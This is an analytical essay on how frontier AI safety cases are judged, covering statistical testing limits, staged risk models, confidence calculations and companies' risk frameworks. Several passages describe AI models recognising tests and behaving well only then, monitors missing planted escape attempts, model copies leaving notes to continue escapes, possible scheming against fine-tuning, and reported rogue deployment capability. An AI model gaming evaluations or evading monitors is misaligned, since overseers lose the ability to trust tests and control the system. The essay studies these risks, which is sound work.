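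But that saving depends on assuming that a flaw would cause a failure once in 10,000 trials. If it would cause one only once in 100,000 trials, the same clean record lowers the probability of a flaw only from 10% to 7.6%. Prior evidence helps most when it indicates how a hidden flaw would show up, and such evidence is scarce for frontier models. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not the levels that the most critical systems require. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

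### Why AI tests prove less

The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials that represent real use, and AI tests rarely meet either condition. A developer can easily run 3 million automated conversations with a chatbot, but even if none fails, the result usually won't show that the chatbot meets a limit of 1 in a million per conversation.

Testers usually produce large numbers of trials by varying a smaller number of scenarios. Suppose they write 3,000 scenarios, run 1,000 variations of each, and see no failures. If the model handles every variation of a scenario in the same way, they have in effect run only 3,000 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. Most real test sets probably fall between these extremes. Testers could work out where by checking whether failures cluster in particular scenarios, but they can't do this when there are no failures.

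Real use also differs from testing. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. They had in mind ordinary differences between customers' sites, but people who want to misuse an AI model deliberately search for inputs that make its safeguards fail. A weakness that random testing would expose once in a billion conversations may take a determined attacker an afternoon to find, and the attacker can then use it every time. During training, the model also changes from week to week, so the developer's test results are for an earlier version.

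The most troubling difference is "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the concerns of 22 experts who attended a workshop on AI risk. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Three million clean trials then provide only as much evidence as 30,000 trials it didn't recognise, and the upper bound rises to 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, even a billion clean trials provide no evidence about how it will behave outside tests.

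### Modelling a harm in stages

Risk modellers break a harm such as a pandemic or a cyberattack on a power grid into stages, estimate each stage and combine the estimates. They do this because nobody can run trials to see how often an AI model would help cause such a harm. American nuclear regulators used this method on a large scale in a 1975 study of reactor safety, and several groups have since adapted it to AI.

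Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe one version. Modellers choose a scenario, split it into factors they can estimate, and estimate each factor for attackers who have no AI. They then pick indicators of a model's ability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score. An invented ransomware scenario shows how the factors combine:

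| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that the malware then works | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of then reaching the goal | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $90 million |

Modellers can multiply the chances because each is conditional on success in the stage before it. Experts give a range for each factor, and the modellers turn each range into a probability distribution. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws one value from each distribution, multiplies the values to get a figure for annual damage, and repeats this many thousands of times. If 3% of the results exceed $1 billion, the modellers can report a 3% probability that annual damage will exceed $1 billion.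 A developer would need this kind of estimate to compare a risk with a numerical limit.

The answer depends on which experts are asked, and a pilot study showed how much they can differ. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a single stage of an attack, in which a criminal group that has already got into a large company's systems tries to create and deploy malware. They told the experts that the group's chance of success without AI was 25%. They then described five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and asked for each one what the chance would be if that task were the hardest the group's AI model could solve. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest.

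The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. They worked in two groups with identical materials, and the groups disagreed sharply. For the hardest task, the final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group and 38% and 38% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals lacked technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that real malware development was much messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well. Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group, but the two groups remained far apart. If the organisers had run only one group, the experts would have appeared to agree, but on a range that depended on which group was chosen.

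If experts disagree by a factor of two about each of five stages, and the same experts are always the more worried ones, these disagreements multiply, and their final answers differ by a factor of 32.

In December 2025, a larger study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Using the Delphi method, the experts gave estimates for one scenario, discussed them, and then revised them. That scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompting it to play five different experts.

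On the one scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The humans also disagreed among themselves, especially about quantities. One person's figure for the number of attackers with AI was a third of the figure without AI, which that person had apparently overlooked.

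Seven of the nine models showed more risk with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI, while two showed less. Part of the drop in those two arose because the simulated experts gave narrower uncertainty ranges than those in the baseline without AI, which removed some very costly outcomes and lowered the average. This is a serious weakness when assessing catastrophic risk, where rare and very costly outcomes matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

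Biological risks are even harder to estimate. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity experts have no comparable record of attacks and must reason about events that have not happened.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* has assessors place the likelihood of each harm in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of giving a precise figure. They also record the assumptions behind the choice. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

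Probability bands avoid false precision, but they widen when modellers combine them. Suppose a scenario has four stages, and experts know the probability of each only to within a factor of ten. The product could vary by a factor of 10,000. Even if the errors are independent and so partly cancel, the middle 90% of possible answers spans a factor of about 80, which is too wide to distinguish 5 in a million from 50 in a million.

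Most modellers assume that the uncertainties in different stages are independent, and Jackson and colleagues report that modellers rarely justify this assumption. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose that an attack has five stages, and that the chance of success in each is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If the stages are independent, the average chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the chances are instead all 10% or all 50%, depending on how good the AI model turns out to be, the average is about 1.6%, more than six times as high.

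Modellers can represent such links, but even ten factors form 45 pairs to consider. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it. They let modellers update every connected estimate when new evidence arrives. But a factor with ten yes-or-no influences needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to supply most of them.

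Nobody has a good way to check the results. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but there are no such records for the catastrophes in question, which have never happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as testing whether small changes in the inputs lead to large changes in the answer, and building several models on different assumptions to see whether they agree. Both can expose a bad model, but several models can agree because their builders made the same mistake. To show that it has met a limit, a developer also needs an upper bound on the total risk. Any set of scenarios covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so participants in the workshop thought that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound.

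### Confidence in the argument itself

A safety case may contain good estimates and still rest on a doubtful argument. Some researchers have therefore tried to calculate how confident a reader should be that the whole argument holds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does this for a case that an AI system cannot give meaningful help with cyberattacks. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method developed by safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Reviewers check the logic of the argument and look for defeaters before they assign a probability to each basic claim and combine the probabilities.

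Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of the case: the claim that if someone used the model in a new kind of cyberattack, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. That claim depends on three others, to which they gave illustrative probabilities:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day (60%).
- Staff update the safety case within five more days (90%).
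- The developer takes the model offline within one day after that (80%).

It also depends on four background assumptions, for example that no delays occur between these steps and that drills resemble a real emergency.

If all seven components are independent, the probability that they all hold is the product of their separate probabilities. The three main claims alone give 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%, and the background assumptions reduce this to about 20%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts about the three main claims are 40%, 10% and 20%, which leaves at least 30% confidence. Adding the doubts about the background assumptions brings the total above 100%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven components would have to be about 99.3% certain, and these seven were only a small part of the full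 case.

The problem grows with the number of claims in the argument. Suppose a safety case depends on 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To be 95% confident in the whole case, a reader would need to be about 99.7% confident in each claim.

However, the claims may not be independent. If they are either all true or all false, the probability that all 20 are true is 95%. If no two are ever false together, it is zero, because the 20 separate 5% chances of being false add up to 100%. A reader who knows only that each claim is 95% likely can conclude just that the probability is between zero and 95%.

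Multiplying the probabilities of the claims is too pessimistic when the claims tend to be true together. The same competent team may be responsible for monitoring, updating the case and shutting the model down, and a team that does one of these well is more likely to do the others well. Multiplying also gives a lower result when an author states a hidden assumption, because this adds another number below 100%, even though the case depended on the assumption all along. It also leaves out the benefit of backup arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 36% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 59%. Even when an argument fails, its conclusion may be true. If a developer claims it can shut down a model within seven days but takes eight, the claim is false, but the delay may not have caused any harm.

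Multiplying the probabilities gives too high a result when claims tend to fail in different circumstances. For example, a more sensitive monitor might catch more attacks but flood staff with false alarms and slow the shutdown, so strengthening one claim would weaken another. The result is also too high if the authors are overconfident about every claim. If the 20 claims are each 90% likely instead of 95%, the probability that all of them hold drops from 36% to 12%. The calculation covers only the listed claims, so it leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of.

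Multiplying probabilities as if they were independent can make a calculated risk too high or too low when shared causes are present. If an argument needs every claim to be true, the calculation understates the chance that they all are, and so overstates the risk. It understates the risk when only one of several safeguards needs to work, because the safeguards are more likely to fail together than the product of their failure probabilities suggests. A safety case for a frontier model is likely to include both calculations, so a reviewer can't correct for dependence by shifting the final figure in one direction.

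Barrett and colleagues also used a language model in place of human experts to estimate whether particular defeaters were valid. It gave a 71% probability that cyber risks would develop faster than monitoring, and a 19% probability that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning. When they repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates varied by only a few percentage points. So the procedure is repeatable, but a model with a consistent bias would also give similar answers each time.

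Many safety professionals distrust such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems. They would use it to compare versions of an argument or decide where more work would help. A frontier model that could cause a catastrophe is among the most critical systems, so they would not rely on the calculation for the most important decision about it.

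### What rough numbers can still do

Defenders of quantitative methods can accept most of this and still want numerical estimates. Murray and colleagues argue that specific estimates let experts pinpoint where they disagree. The experts in the pilot study might all have agreed that a powerful model would give criminals "significant help". Their disagreement about whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks became clear only when they had to choose between 38% and 70%. Researchers can investigate that question, for instance by giving only some volunteers access to a model and comparing how well the two groups do on realistic tasks.

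Rough numbers also show where an argument is weakest. In the seven-day example, raising confidence in the monitoring claim from 60% to 90% would lift the overall figure from 20% to 30%. Raising confidence that staff would update the safety case on time to 100% would lift it only to 22%. The developer should therefore work on monitoring first, even if all the figures are somewhat wrong.

The same reasoning helps a developer choose which new evidence to collect. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident in a claim after one successful test. A near-copy of that test would succeed 99% of the time if the claim were true and 97% of the time if it were false. Another success would therefore raise the reviewer's confidence only to 80.3%. Success on a very different test, which would succeed 95% of the time if the claim were true but only 50% if it were false, would raise it to 88%. A developer that reports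 thousands of similar tests may therefore give reviewers less reason for confidence than one that reports a few very different tests.

These are good reasons to estimate risks, but they don't show that anyone can verify compliance with a strict limit. To rank safeguards, a developer only needs estimates that are in roughly the right order. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may disagree widely about the expected damage and still agree about which safeguard would help most. But to show that a risk is below 1 in a million, the developer needs the absolute figure to be right, including the risk from every scenario the analysis left out.

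Numerical limits are much more useful for showing that a system is too dangerous than for showing that it is safe enough. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, and a careful model of one scenario puts the risk at 1 in 100. That estimate would have to be a thousand times too high for the system to meet the limit, and any scenarios missing from the model could only add to the risk. If the estimate were 1 in 10 million instead, the risk would appear to be a hundred times below the limit, but a single omitted scenario could put the total above it.

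Numerical limits can also work for parts of a system. Verifying that a monitor misses no more than 1 in 100 planted escape attempts takes about 300 trials without a miss, as long as the attempts are varied and realistic. A regulator could set such requirements now and tighten them as testing improves. It could also refuse permission when a credible estimate is far above the limit for catastrophic risk. An estimate below the limit would not be enough to grant permission, and the regulator would have to judge the rest of the case on the quality of its argument and evidence.

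## Judging a case sufficient without a number

Regulators approve airliner software without asking for its probability of failure, because no feasible amount of testing could supply one. The FAA's limit of 1 in a billion applies to failures of the aircraft's systems. For the code itself, regulators ask whether the programmers followed a standard called DO-178C, which lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft and 26 for software whose failure would be a minor problem.

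A qualitative sufficiency judgment is a decision that a safety case is good enough, based on the quality of its argument and evidence. Reviewers who decide this way still need to know what would make them reject a case.

### What would count as failing

Feakins and colleagues quote a definition from established practice that requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case". A case is valid if its smaller claims imply its conclusion. It must also be complete, covering every hazard known to matter, and a competent reader who has seen the evidence should find it convincing.

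The invented case for resuming a training run isn't valid, because the model could do harm without leaving the cluster. The case would be incomplete if the developer's staff had recorded a hazard that it left out. It would be unconvincing if security specialists who read about the 400 failed break-out attempts still expected the model to find a way out. Feakins and colleagues found a subtler fault in a published sketch of a safety case. The sketch backed the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone, and didn't explain why the evidence supported the claim. Readers might find such test results impressive, but they couldn't check the step from the results to the claim.

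Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter standard, "indefeasible confidence", which requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Minor doubts are acceptable. For example, if staff took 70 seconds instead of a minute to halt the run in one drill, the delay doesn't affect the conclusion when serious damage would take hours. The three planted escape attempts that the monitor missed are more serious, because a model could exploit anything they had in common. The case fails until the developer explains them. Reviewers have to search for doubts like these, since a case can seem free of doubt just because nobody has looked.

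If this standard were applied strictly, most cases that rely on a capable model's good behaviour in tests would fail, because the model may have recognised the tests. A developer could still pass by relying on safeguards that would work even if the model misbehaved.

A third standard is that rigour must match criticality. A developer fails this standard if it prepares for a potentially catastrophic training run with only the checks it would use for a routine update, even if every claim in its safety case happens to be true. Feakins and colleagues think arguments about an organisation's culture and training matter more as capability grows, whereas an earlier paper by Hilton and colleagues implied that they matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues seem right wherever people are part of the safeguard, since an alarm is of little use if the engineer on duty is afraid to stop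 an expensive run. But only experience can show how much safety rigorous work provides, and there is little experience with frontier AI so far.

The easiest standard to check is whether the required safeguards are in place. A case fails if a safeguard is missing or doesn't cover some route to the model. Anthropic, for example, relies on filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the unfiltered chats took place over eleven months, starting in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the filters.

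Even a full set of safeguards may not be enough, and people may disagree about whether a model is capable enough to require them. For example, METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

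### What AI safety cases have dropped

People who write safety cases for AI justify the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues think these people have borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. The record comes from the whole practice, so it gives little reason to expect the same results from a small part of it.

In established practice, engineers begin by listing hazards in a hazard log, which also records what they are doing about each one. They try to remove each hazard, then to make it less likely or less harmful, and finally they record the remaining risk and who has accepted it. They keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues object when AI researchers split this work into pieces, such as a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at the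 next. They also object to turning successful arguments into fixed rules, since safety cases exist to let engineers argue from the details of a particular system.

They illustrate the process with a model that can help people make weapons. This ability comes partly from the training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything dangerous, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. That method is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment to reduce the remaining risk. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and someone has to accept that risk too. A reviewer who sees a record of these decisions can challenge each one, which isn't possible with the final test results alone.

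Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own case, whose top-level claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this claim with controls on help with weapons and on deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, they cover development, deployment and the period afterwards. The sketch shows how to arrange an argument, but it would fail the test of completeness because controlling these two hazards doesn't rule out catastrophes from others. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which hazards a frontier case should include.

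Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Their reply is convincing only if the people writing the case also collect evidence against the system. A hazard log could help, because staff make many of the entries before anyone knows what the case's conclusion will be.

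The paper contains no rule for deciding when an argument is good enough. ALARP comes closest, because it would let a reviewer fail a case by naming a practicable safeguard the developer had not adopted. But on its own, ALARP would let a very dangerous system pass if its developer had no affordable improvements left to make.

### What the companies promise

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, a developer whose models could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage should make a "strong argument" that the models won't do so. Once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up their work, analyses of the threat should meet "very high evidentiary standards". AI that capable may also be able to tamper with the evidence about itself.

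These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if its rivals don't. It does promise to report the risk that remains after its safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic doesn't define what counts as a strong argument. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge.

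SaferAI, a research organisation, examined the wording of companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In the version of its framework that SaferAI assessed, OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. It promised to "halt further development" at its critical capability thresholds. Its conditions for trusting its protection against a misaligned model included that the model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously". Google DeepMind linked its Critical Capability Levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and set no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" for misalignment.

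Testers could refute OpenAI's condition about autonomy by giving the model a job and leaving it to work alone. They couldn't refute a condition that relies on "strong" or "heightened" in the same way, because the meaning of those words depends on the reader. But a condition that is easy to test may still be the wrong one, because a model that can work alone isn't necessarily dangerous.

SaferAI's researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the company didn't mention it, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median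 of 18%. A company that matched the best score any company received on each criterion would have reached 54%.

Meta scored highest for setting a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Nearly all the others scored below 10%. The companies did better at describing their tolerance in words. Meta scored 75% for listing the outcomes it must prevent, OpenAI and xAI scored at least 50%, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. No company scored more than 10% for combining severity with probability, so none had settled how small the chance of these outcomes should be.

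The researchers scored what companies had written down, so a company could do well by making promises that it later broke, or badly by keeping good practices private. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The version of Anthropic's policy they scored was from May 2025, and the company has since rewritten it. Some criteria reward numbers, so people who prefer qualitative judgments could dispute part of the low scores. But almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept, and that would be harder to excuse because a company can do it without numbers.

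### How much "very low" can cover

Companies' verdicts on their own models are just as open to interpretation. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the risk "very low but not negligible".

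One reader could take a "very low" or "negligible" risk to mean 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 100, and both would be using the words normally. Most people would call a 1 in 100 chance of rain very low, but few would call a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an operation negligible.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and a new safeguard would halve the risk for $100 million. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, the safeguard is worth $5 million at a risk of 1 in 10,000 and $500 million at 1 in 100. Two board members who both accepted a risk described as "very low but not negligible" could therefore have good reason to vote differently on whether to buy it.

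METR faces the same complaint about its own work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The main finding, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. The complaint is that METR gave no probabilities. Readers can infer from "plausibly" that the danger deserves attention, but not whether it justifies stopping work, because a 0.01% chance of catastrophe calls for a very different response from a 1% chance.

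Verbal ratings are also difficult to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe misalignment that affects most of their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four claims, two using the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability of such misalignment, and each claim alone would lower this to 15% for "unlikely" or 30% for "somewhat unlikely". If the four claims are independent, together they lower it to about 0.6%, but if they all depend on the assumption that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, the reader may have reason to go no lower than about 15%.

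A safety case may depend considerably on the model not being good at acting covertly. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic acknowledges many of its claims would fail if its models had this skill.

### Why some people prefer words

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people will assume such a figure is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one.

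The spread of published forecasts supports Gold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The periods may differ, but extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so the disagreement is probably larger than it looks. A safety case, though, covers only one system for a limited time, and testers can measure how often some of its safeguards fail.

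A number also gives a developer a target. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five factors, and staff who want to resume a run set each one a third lower than they otherwise would. Each choice might be easy to defend, but together they reduce the estimate by a factor of almost eight.

Another argument for qualitative judgment is that reviewers can use evidence that is hard to quantify. Anthropic argues that it would probably notice if its models misbehaved. Thezvi replies that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites on three occasions, and that the company found out only in a later review. Reviewers would struggle to say exactly how much this should change the probability that Anthropic would catch the next problem, but they can see that it seriously weakens the argument and ask for better monitoring.

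### What words can hide

People who want numbers can reply that agreement on a word like "low" may mean very little. Thezvi, like Anthropic, would rate the overall misalignment risk as low, but rejects Anthropic's claim that its list of threats is sufficient. Readers who saw only the ratings would conclude that the two agreed.

A verbal rating can also combine the level of risk with the confidence behind it. Anthropic changed its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. According to thezvi, the company thought its main claims supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. That was sensible, because a small chance of a much higher risk can dominate the average. If there is a 99% chance that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 900. If the chance of the higher risk rises to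 5%, the average is about 1 in 200. But readers can't tell from the rating alone whether the developer has become less certain or has found new evidence of danger, and a developer would respond to these differently.

The standard may also weaken unnoticed. Between the two reports, Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological weapons. Thezvi thought the first change was fine but worried that the second narrowed attention to one route to a weapon. Thezvi expects developers to alter a threshold or find a way around it when a model that seems harmless crosses it. A developer can loosen a numerical limit too, but the change is easier to see. Others can also detect tuned numbers more easily than a carefully chosen adjective, provided the developer publishes a calculation they can repeat.

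The arguments for judging a safety case in words rather than numbers are strongest as reasons not to let a calculation make the decision, and much weaker as reasons for reviewers to withhold their estimates. Reviewers could base their decision on the quality of the argument and still publish a rough probability with their verdict.

### Combining words and numbers

One way to combine words and numbers is to give each term a fixed probability range. In aviation, "extremely improbable" means a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight-hour or less. "Extremely remote" goes from there to about 1 in 10 million, and "remote" from there to about 1 in 100,000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for anything up to 1%.

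The IPCC's scale would be little help with a catastrophe, because 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 both fall in its lowest category. A scale for frontier AI would need finer divisions among small probabilities. For example, "low" could mean between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year, "very low" between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and "negligible" anything smaller. If an estimate's uncertainty spanned two categories, the assessor would have to report both. Otherwise the fixed ranges would create the false precision that the words were meant to avoid.

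The IPCC also reports confidence separately, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence. With a similar system, Anthropic could have kept its August rating at "very low" and lowered its confidence from high to medium, if only its confidence had changed.

Safety integrity levels connect numbers and judgment by combining a target failure rate at each level with prescribed methods for reaching it. Feakins and colleagues would like similar industry standards for particular AI hazards. Developers could start to write them now, but they don't yet know which methods achieve which failure rates in a frontier model.

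A simpler hybrid would need no new standard. Each reviewer would write down a probability before the group discussed its verdict, and the group would publish the range. Suppose three reviewers all intend to call the risk of resuming a run "low", but their private estimates are 1 in 20,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50. Even if none of these figures is accurate, the third is a hundred times the second, and the group should find out why before the run resumes.

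## Residual risk from failure modes nobody has identified

An unknown failure mode is a way for an AI system to cause harm that nobody who wrote or reviewed its safety case has identified. It is part of the residual risk, but reviewers who write down a probability before they confer are each estimating the dangers they know about. No estimate includes unknown failure modes unless someone makes a separate allowance for them.

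### Four kinds of doubt

Someone reviewing the invented case for resuming a training run might face any of these:

| Kind of doubt | Example |
|---|---|
| A known hazard of uncertain probability | The model may break out of the cluster. After 400 failed attempts, the chance per attempt could still be as high as 1 in 133. |
| A recorded but unresolved defeater | The monitor missed three of the 100 planted escape attempts, and nobody knows why. |
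| An error in the argument | The developer assumes that the isolation and the monitor fail independently, but both depend on the same login system. |
| A hazard missing from the analysis | Copies of the model leave notes for one another, so that each can continue an escape attempt where the last one stopped. |

Only the known hazard fits easily into a risk estimate, because the reviewer can assign probabilities to the possible values and take the average. The unresolved defeater is harder to include, because the reviewer can only guess at its effect until someone explains the three misses. An error in the argument can't be included, because anyone who knew about it would correct it. A missing hazard can't be included either, because it is no longer missing once someone writes it down.

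A doubt can change from one kind to another. In the invented case, the danger of planted code was a missing hazard until a reviewer raised it, and then it became a defeater. If the developer then studies how often engineers copy code out of the cluster, the danger becomes a known hazard with a rough probability. A thorough search for hazards therefore makes a safety case look worse, even though the case is then a better guide to the risk.

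Official procedures tend to start from known hazards. Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) promise to identify systemic risks through a structured process, analyse "each identified systemic risk", and decide on that basis whether to proceed. A risk that the process misses gets no analysis. Signatories also promise to report serious incidents, which may reveal a missed risk, but only after something has gone wrong.

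### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk estimate normally holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. They were writing about particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth, but their formula applies to any catastrophe. If *X* means that the catastrophe happens and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

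P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound, times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, times the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a training run at 1 in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The total is

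0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101,

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the developer's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Further work on the known hazards would barely reduce the total risk here. If the developer cut its own estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, the total would fall by only 1%. Reducing the chance of a flaw in the argument from 1% to 0.1%, perhaps by having a second team rebuild it from scratch, would lower the total about ninefold.

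Uncertainty usually works in both directions, but Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of a flaw raises the estimated risk because the starting figure is so low. If someone has put a risk at 1 in a million, nearly every other value it could have is higher. Allowing for a flaw would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

The lower the claimed probability of a disaster, the less that figure matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped analyse the danger of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. A figure like that may follow correctly from its assumptions, but the chance that the assumptions are wrong is always higher than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

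The formula might not be appropriate here. But a reader who is 90% sure that developers' figures should stand as given, and only 10% sure that the correction is right, would still get about 1 in 90,000 after weighting the two answers by those probabilities. That is eleven times the developer's figure.

Reviewers who use the formula also have to be consistent about what counts as a flaw. If 30% of safety cases contain some error, most of them harmless, and the average risk among those cases is 1 in 3,000, the product is 1 in 10,000. If only serious errors count, the chance of a flaw might be 1% and the risk when there is one 1%, which gives the same answer. But multiplying the 30% chance of any error by the 1% risk from a serious error would make the total thirty times too high.

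### Where the two inputs could come from

The rate at which experts' arguments have failed in the past is one guide to the chance that a new one is flawed. Ord and colleagues looked at retractions in medical journals. The raw rate was about 6 papers in 100,000, but one analysis estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that adjusted rate is a minimum for the share of papers that are flawed, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

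Another way to estimate the chance that a safety argument contains an error is to count its steps. The safety report for the RHIC, an American collider, relied on a paper that took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of one kind of disaster was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the claimed risk.

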